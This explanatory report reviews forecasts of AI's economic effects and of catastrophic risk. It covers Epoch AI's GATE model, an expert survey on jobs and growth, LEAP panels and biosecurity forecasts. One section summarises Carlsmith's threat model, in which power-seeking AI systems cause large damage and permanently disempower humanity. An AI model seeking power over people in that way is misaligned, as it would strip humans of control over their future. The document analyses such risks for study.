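Epoch AI describes GATE's results as conditional forecasts, not its own predictions, and considers the numbers much less reliable than the general pattern. With the default settings, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho think is extremely unlikely. Ege Erdil, who started the project, has said that he doesn't expect American growth to average 30% over the next ten years.

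GATE's clearest mismatch with reality so far is on investment. Its default calculation is that the world should have spent $25 trillion on AI in 2025, about a quarter of its output. Potlogea and Ho explain that workers worldwide earn around $50 trillion a year, so bringing full automation forward is worth an enormous amount. They think companies may be investing too little, but admit that GATE may also be wrong in ways that investors can see.

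The planner knows in advance that AI will eventually do every task, which real investors don't know. The optional uncertainty setting makes the planner less sure of this. In the version Potlogea and Ho ran, the planner gives a 50% chance that automation stops at 30% of tasks. Combined with the brake on research, this lowers initial investment from 24% of world output to about 15%. But automation in the simulated world still continues to 100%, because *GATE* assumes full automation whatever the planner believes.

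Potlogea and Ho find it hard to understand why many economists are so confident that growth won't explode. Their simulations are good evidence against the claim that bottlenecks between tasks would be enough to prevent it. But someone who doubts that AI will learn to do most tasks has no reason to be persuaded by them, because GATE assumes that it will. GATE also lets digital workers replace people in physical jobs without robots, and leaves out shortages of training data. However, it also excludes any effect of AI on other technologies, which would make growth faster.

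GATE is of little use for forecasting wages and jobs. Cunningham says it forecasts that wages rise dramatically and then collapse, but according to the paper, the current version can't model wages, prices or interest rates. Users choose whether displaced workers all move smoothly to other tasks or permanently leave the labour force, so an unemployment figure from GATE would mainly reflect that choice.

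### Models from 2026

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, base their model on American history. According to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), they attribute around half of past growth to automation. They find that machines have improved at individual tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people, so handing a task to a machine brings gains for years. But they treat tasks as weak links, so the slowest-improving ones hold back the rest. If software is 2% of the economy, for example, unlimited free software makes the economy only about 2% richer. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes that growth won't accelerate until machines can do the vast majority of these tasks.

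Their results still depend heavily on how fast AI improves. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) quotes the paper's estimates that output will be 4% higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable after 2100. In the paper's fastest scenario, where everything improves as fast as computer chips, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). The blogger expects at least 30% by then, mainly because he expects automation to come sooner. In a weak-link model, people who do the tasks machines can't do are the scarce input, so slow automation tends to support wages as well as restrain growth.

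*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) makes progress depend on the data that people produce while working. Workers therefore help train their own replacements, and wages stagnate in the long run if automation approaches 100%. But automation slows over time. Without new investment in capital, the share of tasks left to people follows a power law, which might mean 50% after 10 years, 25% after 20 and 12.5% after 40. Workers would have much longer to adjust than if the share halved every ten years.

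*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats capability as a separate variable between effective compute and output. Its effect on the economy depends on an elasticity, the percentage by which output rises when capability rises by 1%. If capability is measured by time horizon, a tenfold longer horizon raises output by 2.3% with an elasticity of 0.01 and by 26% with an elasticity of 0.1. The paper finds little direct evidence for the true value, since AI's measured contribution to output is still small compared with its measured capabilities. Even a perfect forecast of time horizons may therefore not be enough to forecast growth.

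A single measure of capability is even less useful for predicting wages. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) uses two: the share of tasks that AI does in place of people, and how much AI raises people's productivity in tasks that still need them. A system that finds errors in invoices for a clerk to correct raises the clerk's productivity, while one that pays the invoices by itself takes over the task. The two systems might have the same time horizon, but only the first would give the clerk's employer a reason to pay more for the clerk's work.

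## Expert forecasts of jobs and growth

Two economists who predict very different job losses may disagree about how AI will develop, or only about what employers will do with it. It is hard to tell which from published models, because each makes its own assumption about AI. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked the same people about both AI and the economy, so they could separate these two sources of disagreement.

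### The survey

Between October 2025 and February 2026, 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public completed the survey, which took about eight hours on average. The AI experts were 27 people from AI companies and 25 policy researchers. Everyone forecast the American economy in 2030 and 2050, both unconditionally and assuming that AI in 2030 best matches the Forecasting Research Institute's slow, moderate or rapid scenario.

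They also estimated the probability of each scenario. On average, economists gave slow progress 38.6%, moderate progress 47.4% and rapid progress 14.0%. AI experts gave rapid progress only slightly more, 16.1%. These figures are probabilities, unlike the 23% from the first wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), so a reader can use them in a calculation.

Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, of whom 121 (2.5%) took part. The 69 economists who took part were less experienced and more often European than those invited, so the researchers gave more weight to the underrepresented groups. Only two of the 69 came from the group of well-known economists.

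### Growth, participation and unemployment in 2050

| Median economist's forecast for 2050 | Recent figure | Unconditional | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly economic growth | 2.4% | 2.5% | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Labour force participation rate | 62.6% | 58.3% | 59.2% | 57.0% | 55.0% |
| Unemployment rate | 4% | 5% | 5% | 6% | 6% |
| Workers' share of national income | 55.5% | 50% | 52% | 50% | 45% |
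| Wealth owned by the richest 10% of households | 71.2% | 75% | 73.1% | 75% | 80% |
| Work hours assisted by generative AI | 3.4% | 40% | 25% | 44.7% | 62% |

Small differences in growth compound, so at the rates economists expect, the American economy would be about 40% larger in 2050 after rapid progress than after slow progress. But Karger and colleagues see historical parallels for the growth, participation and wealth figures in the last column. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a shorter account of the survey, notes that annual participation was last below 60% in the 1960s, when far fewer women had jobs. AI experts expected more disruption from rapid progress, with 8% unemployment and 5.3% growth in 2050, though that growth rate is still far below the 30% in Epoch AI's GATE model.

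Unemployment hardly rises, partly because of how statisticians define it. A clerk who loses a job and gives up looking for another leaves the labour force and no longer counts as unemployed. The participation rate falls when this happens, but it also falls when people retire or choose to stop working.

In May 2025 Dario Amodei suggested that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years. The median economist thought there was only a 10% chance of unemployment above 9.9% in 2030, even if AI progress was rapid.

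The median forecasts are very uncertain. Under rapid progress, the median economist's 80% range for 2050 runs from 1% to 7% for growth and from 45.5% to 61% for participation. When Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' individual forecasts, they found about a one-in-seven chance that rapid progress would bring participation below 45%.

### How rapid progress comes to cost 10 million jobs

Karger and colleagues estimate that AI would account for about 10 million lost jobs by 2050 if progress is rapid. The calculation is short:

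1. Participation was 62% in February 2026. Under rapid progress it falls to 55.0%, a drop of 7 points.
2. Under slow progress it falls to 59.2%, a drop of 2.8 points, which they attribute mostly to ageing and other causes unrelated to AI.
3. The difference is 4.2 points. The United States has about 270 million people aged 16 or over outside the armed forces and institutions such as prisons, and 4.2% of them is 11.3 million.
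4. They round this down to 10 million because the inputs are so imprecise.

The estimate applies only if progress is rapid. The same calculation with the unconditional forecast gives 0.9 points, or 2.4 million people.

It also leaves out people who lose their jobs and keep looking. If unemployment were 5% under slow progress and 6% under rapid progress, the share of adults with a job would be 56.2% and 51.7%, a gap of about 12 million people. The choice of baseline affects the estimate more. The Congressional Budget Office expects participation of 62.2% in 2050. If that forecast is a better guide to a world with little AI progress, rapid progress would lower participation by 7.2 points, or 19 million people. But some of those who leave the labor force might be glad to, since economists also expect faster AI progress to raise the median household's income.

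Economists expect manual jobs to shrink more than office jobs as a share of the labour force. If AI progresses rapidly, they expect skilled trades and industrial jobs to fall from 13% to 8% of the labour force by 2050, while business and analytical jobs stay at about 20% and care and service jobs grow from 46% to 57%. Clerks are an exception among office workers, as economists ranked them near the bottom of occupations for expected job growth to 2030. Karger and colleagues found no relationship between these rankings and a common measure of exposure to AI, so analysts who treat exposure as a forecast of job losses are making a prediction that these economists don't share.

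Economists thought retraining displaced workers could add one percentage point to labor force participation in 2030 under rapid progress. That is a little under half of the 2.2-point gap they expected between the slow and rapid scenarios by then.

### Splitting disagreement about AI from disagreement about the economy

To measure where the differences come from, Karger and colleagues split the variance of the forecasts into four parts. They illustrate the method with two imaginary forecasters:

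| | Chance of rapid progress | Growth if progress is rapid | Growth otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 40% | 8.0%, standard deviation 0.9 | 2.0%, standard deviation 0.6 |
| Forecaster B | 10% | 6.0%, standard deviation 0.9 | 2.4%, standard deviation 0.6 |

Giving A and B equal weight, the chance of rapid progress is 25%. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. **Uncertainty about the economy.** Even if A and B knew which scenario would happen, they would be unsure about growth. The average variance is 0.25 × 0.9² + 0.75 × 0.6², or 0.47.
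2. **Disagreement about the economy.** A and B expect different growth in the same scenario, 8% against 6% and 2% against 2.4%. This adds 0.19.
3. **The gap between scenarios.** A thinks rapid progress is four times as likely as B does, so A's 8% gets four times the weight of B's 6%, for an average of 7.6%. Average growth otherwise is 2.24%. The variance from not knowing the scenario is 0.25 × 0.75 × (7.6 − 2.24)², or 5.39.
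4. **Disagreement about AI.** Using those two averages, A's 40% chance of rapid progress gives expected growth of 4.4%, and B's 10% chance gives 2.8%. The variance between these is 0.65. The other 4.74 of the 5.39 comes from A and B each being unsure which scenario will happen.

The total is 6.05, and dividing each part by it gives the first column below. The other columns show the results for the real economists.

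| Source of variance | A and B | Growth, 2030 | Growth, 2050 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the economy | 8% | 78.7% | 75.3% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about the economy | 3% | 16.1% | 19.4% | 39.7% |
| Uncertainty about AI | 78% | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about AI | 11% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Most of the variance in the real forecasts comes from economists being unsure of their own answers. They disagree with one another far more about the economy than about AI. The method doesn't guarantee this result, since A and B disagree mostly about AI.

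Disagreement about AI contributes so little to the variance partly because economists, on average, expect growth in 2030 to be only about one percentage point higher under rapid progress than otherwise. Two economists whose probabilities of rapid progress differ by 10 points therefore differ by only about 0.1 points in expected growth. Even if 14% of the economists were certain of rapid progress and the rest were certain it wouldn't happen, disagreement about AI would make up only about 5% of the variance, with average growth in each scenario unchanged.

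The median forecasts for 2030 show the same thing more simply. Weighting them by the economists' own probabilities gives

0.386 × 2.0% + 0.474 × 2.6% + 0.14 × 3.3% = 2.5%,

which matches their unconditional forecast. A reader who gives slow progress 10%, moderate progress 40% and rapid progress 50% would get 2.9%. Anyone who accepts the economists' view of the economy can be much more optimistic about AI and still expect fairly ordinary growth.

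### The dispute with Cunningham

Cunningham had reached the opposite conclusion in 2025, writing that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". He was comparing published forecasts, in which Acemoglu assumes AI much like today's while Korinek and Suh assume AI that can eventually do everything. Karger and colleagues compared people who mostly agreed that rapid progress was unlikely, so both conclusions could be right about the groups they describe.

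Other accounts of the dispute don't settle it. Tawil's *The AI Labor Debate*, from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, treats the pace of AI progress and the barriers to adoption as a single dispute, so it can't show which matters more. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* attributes the divergence largely to economists' belief in bottlenecks, which supports Karger and colleagues.

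There are several reasons to doubt the exact percentages:

Respondents gave 10th and 90th percentiles only for the unconditional and rapid forecasts, so Karger and colleagues had to combine the slow and moderate scenarios and infer a forecast for the two together. For example, if an economist expects 2.5% growth overall and 3.3% under rapid progress, and gives rapid progress a 14% chance, growth in the other two scenarios must average 2.4%. Any disagreement about whether progress will be slow or moderate then counts as disagreement about the economy. A quarter of economists gave slow progress a 17% chance or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. But growth in 2030 differs by only 0.6 percentage points between the slow and moderate scenarios, so a 43-point difference in probability changes expected growth by about 0.26 points. The middle half of the economists' unconditional forecasts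 ranges from 2% to 3%, so merging the scenarios probably explains only a small part of the result.

The rapid scenario includes advances in both software and robots. An economist who pictures only the software may expect fewer job losses than one who pictures both, and the method treats this difference as a disagreement about the economy. Karger and colleagues think the effect is small, because respondents who departed from the scenario usually did so in the same way, by assuming better software and worse robots. This makes their answers more comparable, but it also means some respondents were forecasting the effects of less capable AI than the scenario describes.

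The scenarios stop at 2030, so one economist may expect AI to improve enormously by 2050 while another expects it to stall in 2031. Their disagreement about AI would again count as disagreement about the economy. The 39.7% for participation in 2050 is therefore much weaker evidence against Cunningham than the 16.1% for growth in 2030.

Karger and colleagues capped growth forecasts at 10% a year so that a few extreme forecasts wouldn't dominate the variance. Under rapid progress, a quarter of the AI experts expected growth of 10% or more in 2050. Removing the cap would widen both the gap between scenarios and the disagreement within the rapid one, so the cap could bias a comparison of the two in either direction.

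Three-quarters of the economists and three-quarters of the AI experts gave rapid progress a chance of 20% or less. The survey therefore can't show why economists disagree with people who are nearly certain of rapid progress. If those people also expect it to transform the economy, they may resemble forecaster A, and the larger part of their disagreement with economists could be about how fast AI will progress.

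In February 2026, LEAP asked its own panel a shorter version of the survey's questions. The panel's median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, twice as much as the median economist in the main survey, but the median unconditional growth forecast for 2030 was 2.5% in both groups of economists.

Karger and colleagues also divided the economists in two ways and compared their median forecasts of participation in 2050 under rapid progress:

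| Group of economists | Participation in 2050 if progress is rapid |
|---|---|
| Gave rapid progress a higher chance than most | 56.0% |
| Gave it a lower chance than most | 54.3% |
| Expect growth of at least 5% in 2030 if progress is rapid | 46.6% |
| Expect less growth than that | 58.0% |

The last two groups differ by 11.4 points, or about 31 million people. Both were told to assume the same AI, so the gap is hard to explain as a disagreement about the chance of rapid progress. Its exact size is uncertain because the high-growth group includes only 15 economists.

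In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection*, two specialists debate whether explosive economic growth would follow if AI automated the vast majority of human tasks. One puts the chance at 65%, and the other at 10% to 20%.

Cunningham's claim therefore seems wrong about the economists in this survey, at least for growth in 2030. It may still be right about the gap between economists and the most optimistic people at AI companies, few of whom took part in the survey.

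### Why economists expect modest effects

Economists who expected modest growth from very capable AI most often cited slow and uneven adoption. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity, because firms had to reorganise around them. If AI could make the economy 50% more productive once every firm had fully adopted it, adoption over five years would add 8.4 percentage points to growth each year, compared with 2 points over 20 years and 1 point over 40.

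Even in the rapid scenario, economists expect generative AI to assist with only 24% of work hours in 2030. Their unconditional forecast for that year is 10%, which already looks low. Todd reports that people did 5.7% of work tasks with AI's help at the end of 2025. If that figure is comparable with the 3.4% of work hours that Karger and colleagues give for 2024, the same increase each year would take it past 10% by the end of 2027. But even if assisted hours grow fast, productivity gains could still take a long time, because they also depend on firms reorganising.

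Adoption lags can't fully explain the forecasts for 2050. A lag postpones gains, so growth should be much faster once firms have had 20 years to catch up. Yet if AI progresses rapidly, the median economist expects growth of 3.3% a year in the late 2020s and 3.5% in the late 2040s. Economists may expect growth to peak in the 2030s and then fade, but the survey didn't ask about those years. If they don't expect that, they must be assuming that other limits on growth will last longer than the adoption lag.

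Bottlenecks are one such limit, because power plants, data centres and robot factories take years to build, and tasks that still need people can hold back the rest of the economy. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that several economists doubted a developed country could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has.

Demography also slows growth, because an older population has more retired people and lower immigration means fewer new workers. Under rapid progress, economists expect labour productivity to grow by 4% a year around 2050 but the economy to grow by only 3.5%. A shrinking workforce can account for the difference, since a fall in participation from 62% to 55% of adults over 24 years is a decline of about 0.5% a year. AI causes some of that fall, so demography explains only part of it.

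### What past technologies did not do

The main reply to these arguments is that earlier technologies replaced people in some jobs but left plenty of others. Farm workers displaced by tractors moved to factories and offices, and typists displaced by computers moved to other office work. If AI and robots can also do the new jobs as cheaply as people, as the rapid scenario largely assumes, displaced workers will have far fewer jobs to move to.

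The same point weakens the case for long adoption lags, since AI that can run a company could do much of the reorganising itself. Capable robots could help build the power plants too. Demography also matters less for growth if machines can fill the vacancies.

This reply has limits, because people still have to build the first few million robots, and regulators and customers may refuse to let the robots do certain jobs. Karger and colleagues reminded respondents that such obstacles might delay the use of very capable AI. History therefore seems a reasonable guide to the first few years after a breakthrough, when people still make most of the decisions and do most of the building, but it is a much weaker guide to 2050.

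Respondents may also not have fully imagined the rapid scenario. In *Taking AGI Literally*, Cunningham (2026) writes that he worked on the economics of AI for two years without really asking what would happen if computers could do everything people can. He now thinks this might happen, and that "things would go bananas" if it did. Respondents, who had dozens of other questions to answer, may have found it even harder than he did to take this possibility literally. Karger and colleagues also suggest that the historical data shown beside the questions may have kept forecasts too close to past values. They could test this by hiding the data from a random half of respondents, or by asking everyone to describe an ordinary working day in the rapid scenario before forecasting.

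### Employment so far

The employment evidence that Karger and colleagues review, which runs to early 2026, is mixed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to other workers after generative AI spread. Wages in those occupations rose, which could mean firms were hiring fewer beginners and keeping experienced staff. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar fall among young workers in Denmark, but it was unrelated to whether their employers had adopted generative AI. So something else may have caused at least the Danish decline.

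The effects are harder to see across the whole workforce. Davis, at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, found that employment in sectors highly exposed to AI had lagged behind the rest of the economy since late 2022, though wages there had not fallen. Gimbel and colleagues found little change in the mix of occupations.

The small effects so far are consistent with both sides of the argument, since we would expect them if firms take decades to adopt AI or if AI only recently became capable enough to replace many workers. Data that follow individual firms would be more informative than national totals. If firms that adopt the newest AI systems cut far more jobs than similar firms that don't, and their former employees struggle to find other work, the economists' forecasts for the rapid scenario will look too mild.

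## How risk estimates depend on assumed AI progress

An estimate of catastrophic risk from AI has the same two parts as a forecast of job losses: how capable AI will become, and what would happen if it did. If a forecaster's scenarios cover every possibility and don't overlap, the two parts combine as

chance of catastrophe = Σ (chance of scenario × chance of catastrophe in that scenario),

where Σ means adding up over all the scenarios. Suppose Greta gives rapid AI progress a 30% chance, and sees a 10% risk of catastrophe if it happens and 2% if it doesn't. Her total is 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 2%, or 4.4%. Hugo gives rapid progress an 80% chance but thinks it less dangerous, with a risk of 5%, and also says 2% otherwise. His total is 4.4% too. If AI then does progress rapidly, Greta's estimate rises to 10% and Hugo's only to 5%. Someone who knows just the 4.4% can't tell how much news about AI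 capability should change it.

### Carlsmith's six steps

The classic estimate of this kind, Carlsmith's (2021) *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, treats catastrophe as the last step in a sequence. It considers the chance that people will permanently lose control to power-seeking AI systems by 2070. These systems would outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. They would also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people. Carlsmith loosely defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be.

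In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters about the same steps, and Carlsmith reports their answers in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having happened.

| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 80% |
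| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Some systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| 5. AI systems permanently disempower almost everyone | 40% | 5% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six multiplied | 5.1% | 0.2% |

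Step 1 of Carlsmith's estimate is a capability forecast. He doesn't argue for his 65%, which comes from his own view of AI progress, and he invites readers to substitute their own number. His other five steps multiply to 7.9%, so his total is 7.9% of the step 1 probability. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) gave artificial general intelligence, a somewhat different milestone, roughly a 60% chance by 2065. Using 60% for step 1 gives a total of 4.7%, and using 100% gives 7.9%.

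By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his estimate to more than 10%. A change in step 1 alone couldn't have raised it that far, so he must also have become more worried about the later steps or about routes to catastrophe that his argument leaves out.

Step 1 covers only whether the systems arrive by 2070, but the date and speed of their arrival also affect the later steps. On step 3, Carlsmith remarks that 50 years is a long time to learn how to build safe systems. On step 4, he expects smaller accidents to give people some warning. On step 5, he thinks $1 trillion of damage is less likely to grow into a complete loss of control if AI improves slowly.

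Suppose the 65% consists of a 25% chance that the systems arrive before 2040 and a 40% chance that they arrive later. If the remaining steps have a 12% chance of happening after an early arrival and a 5% chance after a late one, the total is 0.25 × 12% + 0.4 × 5%, or 5%. A reader who keeps the 65% but expects all of it before 2040 gets 7.8%. Changing only the dates raises the estimate about as much as becoming certain that the systems will arrive.

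The superforecasters gave step 1 a higher probability than Carlsmith did, yet the product of their probabilities is about 25 times lower than his. Most of the difference comes from steps 4 and 5, where they expected people to limit the damage. Step 6 also contributes, though Carlsmith sees less reason to defer to forecasters there because he regards it as largely a question of ethics. In a separate question in the same project, the superforecasters gave a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070, half the 80% they gave step 1. Carlsmith notes that the two milestones are defined differently but isn't sure they differ enough to explain the gap.

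### Problems with multiplying steps

When superforecasters directly estimated the probability of the whole sequence, they gave 1%, five times the product of their estimates for the individual steps. Some of this gap could come from multiplying medians.

Carlsmith also warns of biases in the method. People find it hard to fully imagine that the earlier steps have happened. Someone who pictures AI systems causing $1 trillion of damage may still answer step 5 as if the world were much as it is now. People are also reluctant to give any step a probability close to 100%, so adding steps tends to lower the overall estimate. A catastrophe could also happen without all six steps, for example through systems with fewer abilities than he describes. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

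To check for the second bias, he rewrote the argument in three steps and gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%. This is a weak check because he tried to keep the two versions consistent.

*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* also objects that the argument treats safety as the default and catastrophe as requiring a long series of events. One could equally ask what must go right for catastrophe to be very unlikely. If three things must go right, each with a 90% chance, the chance that at least one fails is 27%. Neither description is wrong, but someone who tends to say 90% when they think a step will probably go well will get a much higher risk from the second one.

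Carlsmith asks readers not to rely too much on his exact numbers. When he tried low and high values for every step, the total ranged from about 1% to 40%, a far wider range than changing step 1 alone could produce.

### LEAP's forecasts under slow and rapid progress

LEAP avoids long chains by asking directly about the risk in each scenario. In Wave 9, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years, both if AI progress by 2030 is slow and if it is rapid.

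| Median expert forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

A reader can combine these forecasts with any probability of rapid progress. The economists in Karger, Kuusela and colleagues' survey gave it 14% on average. Treating every other outcome as slow, the risk by 2050 is

0.14 × 5% + 0.86 × 1% = 1.6%.

With a 50% chance of rapid progress it is 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 1%, or 3%. The same calculation for all three dates gives:

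| Chance of rapid progress | Risk by 2030 | Risk by 2050 | Risk by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.08% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 14% | 0.2% | 1.6% | 3.1% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 3.0% | 6.0% |
| 100% | 1.0% | 5.0% | 10.0% |

In the 14% row, rapid progress accounts for almost half of the risk by 2050, although it probably won't happen. An analyst who plans only for the most likely scenario would miss that part of the risk.

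The totals count every outcome other than rapid progress as slow, so they are too low if moderate progress is more dangerous than slow progress. The economists gave moderate progress a 47% chance. If it carried the same 5% risk as rapid progress, the total risk by 2050 would be 3.4% instead of 1.6%. The risk assumed for moderate progress can therefore matter as much as whether someone gives rapid progress a 14% or a 50% chance.

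The totals are only illustrative for another reason, which is that they combine medians from different people. The 14% comes from economists in one survey and the catastrophe forecasts from experts in another. Even within a single panel, the medians needn't describe anyone's view. Suppose a panel has three members:

| | Chance of rapid progress | Risk if rapid | Risk otherwise | Own total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
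| Leila | 5% | 40% | 1% | 3.0% |
| Marcus | 14% | 5% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Nina | 60% | 4% | 2% | 3.2% |
| Median | 14% | 5% | 1% | 3.0% |

Combining the first three medians gives 1.6%, but the median of the panellists' own totals is 3.0%. The institute could avoid this discrepancy by asking each panellist for all three numbers and calculating that person's total before taking a median.

LEAP also asked about catastrophes of the same size from any cause. The median expert put the chance of one by 2100 at 15% if AI progresses rapidly. The institute divided each person's AI forecast by their forecast for all causes, and the median share was 67% under rapid progress and roughly 30% under slow progress. Under slow progress, the 2% risk from AI therefore implies a total of almost 7%. Subtracting AI's part leaves about 5% for everything else in both scenarios. These rough figures suggest that experts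 expect faster AI progress to add to the other dangers without changing them much. But panellists disagreed on whether the risk from AI can be separated from the rest. Those who gave AI a high share argued that it is becoming involved in every route to catastrophe, while those who gave it a low share saw the other dangers as substantial on their own.

Smaller harms look far more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage by 2050, while the median superforecaster gave 70% and the public gave 35%. Panellists most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. An estimate of "the risk from AI" can therefore be 62% or 1.6%, depending on how severe the event has to be.

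### Biological risk and a capability that came early

For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, but it rose to 1.5% when they assumed AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments. As yearly rates, those are about one such epidemic every 333 years and one every 67 years.

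The 0.3% already includes some chance that AI would match the virologists. If *q* is that chance and *x* is the risk without the capability, then

0.3% = *q* × 1.5% + (1 − *q*) × *x*.

Because *x* can't be negative, *q* can't be more than 20%. (This also combines medians, so it is approximate.) Such a low chance fits what participants said about timing. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median respondent didn't expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. But the institute's tests with SecureBio showed that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached that level by April 2025.

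Putting the new fact into the formula raises *q* to 100% and multiplies the risk by five, even though the estimate of how dangerous the capability is stays the same. Anyone who still quotes this study's 0.3% is relying on a forecast of AI progress that has failed.

The experts might not give the same 1.5% estimate now. They gave it for a capability that most of them thought was years away, and they may have assumed that AI would by then be much better at everything else too. After learning that a 2025 model already had the capability, some might decide that the test was less informative than they had thought.

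A later survey suggests that something like this happened. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists after August 2025, when o3 had already matched the virologists. Their median for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%, even though the somewhat broader definition also counted outbreaks that cost $1 trillion. The mix of participants was different, so the comparison is loose, but it shows no sign of a jump to 1.5%.

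The same survey asked about a randomised trial that tested whether AI helped 153 novices with laboratory work. Forecasters expected 27% of those with AI and 12% of those with only the internet to complete three core tasks. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%, a difference that was not statistically significant. After hearing this, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their forecasts of an outbreak, nine raised them and 30 made no change. The median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

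So forecasters underestimated AI on a written test and overestimated how much it would help beginners in a laboratory. Both the test and the laboratory trial measure capability in biology, but their results moved the risk estimate in opposite directions. The trial seems more relevant to whether AI lets more people do something dangerous, but it gives little evidence about how much AI helps people who already have laboratory skills. It also used models from mid-2025. Forecasters said that if a repeat with newer models found 25% success with AI and 5% without, their median estimate of the probability of an outbreak would be 0.7%, rising to 1.3% if success with AI were 50%. They expected much smaller gains, with 7% of the AI group succeeding in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030.

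Safeguards affected the experts' risk estimates almost as much as capability did. In one of the 2025 study's scenarios with much more capable AI, the median expert estimated a yearly risk of 1.25%, but this fell to 0.4% if AI companies prevented misuse of their models and suppliers of synthetic genetic material had to screen customers and orders. A forecaster who assumes a capability therefore also has to say which safeguards will exist when it arrives.

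### Experts, superforecasters and extinction

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For extinction from any cause, the figures were 6% and 1%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion, with incentives to share the best arguments, hardly changed either group's forecasts.

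For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI risk. The concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

Different expectations about AI progress can explain only part of such gaps. Suppose experts and superforecasters agreed on how dangerous very capable AI would be, and the experts were certain that it would exist by 2100. For their risk estimate to be 0.38% when the experts' is 3%, superforecasters would have to give very capable AI only a 13% chance of existing by then. But the superforecasters who answered Carlsmith's questions gave his kind of system an 80% chance by 2070. In METR's pilot, the two groups also remained far apart on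 extreme events even when both assumed that AI progress had greatly accelerated. Most of the disagreement must therefore be about what very capable AI would do and how well people would respond.

### Percentages and odds

Alongside the tournament, the institute surveyed 912 college graduates and asked for probabilities in two formats. One was a percentage. The other was "1 in X", which people filled in after seeing examples that included a coin toss and the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning.

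| Median answer, by 2100 | Asked for a percentage | Asked for odds |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million |

Bouchard's *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* points out that the first row is a 750,000-fold change. People asked for a percentage may feel that 1% is about the lowest answer they can give, while people who have just read about lightning are likely to consider much smaller numbers. The second version both changed the format and added examples, so the experiment can't show which had more effect.

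Experts and superforecasters would probably react less, since they work with probabilities more often and many had already thought about these risks. But even a tenfold effect would be larger than the fivefold difference between LEAP's slow and rapid scenarios. The institute could measure the effect by giving each version to half of LEAP's experts.

The ratio between risk estimates changed much less than the estimates themselves when people answered in odds instead of percentages. The median estimate of the risk from AI was 40% of the median for all causes when people gave percentages and 50% when they gave odds. LEAP's finding that rapid progress makes a catastrophe about five times as likely may likewise be more reliable than the 1% and 5% estimates it comes from. However, panellists saw the two scenarios side by side, which could have exaggerated the ratio if they felt they ought to give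 clearly different answers.

### Time to adapt

LEAP's optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves governments and the rest of society less time to adapt. To illustrate with the biological forecasts, suppose it takes six years to introduce the safeguards that cut the yearly risk of an epidemic from 1.25% to 0.4%. If the dangerous capability arrives in five years, the world faces it for one year without them, with a 1.25% chance of an epidemic. If the same capability arrives in one year, the world faces it for five years without the same safeguards, and the chance is 1 − 0.9875^5, or 6.1%.

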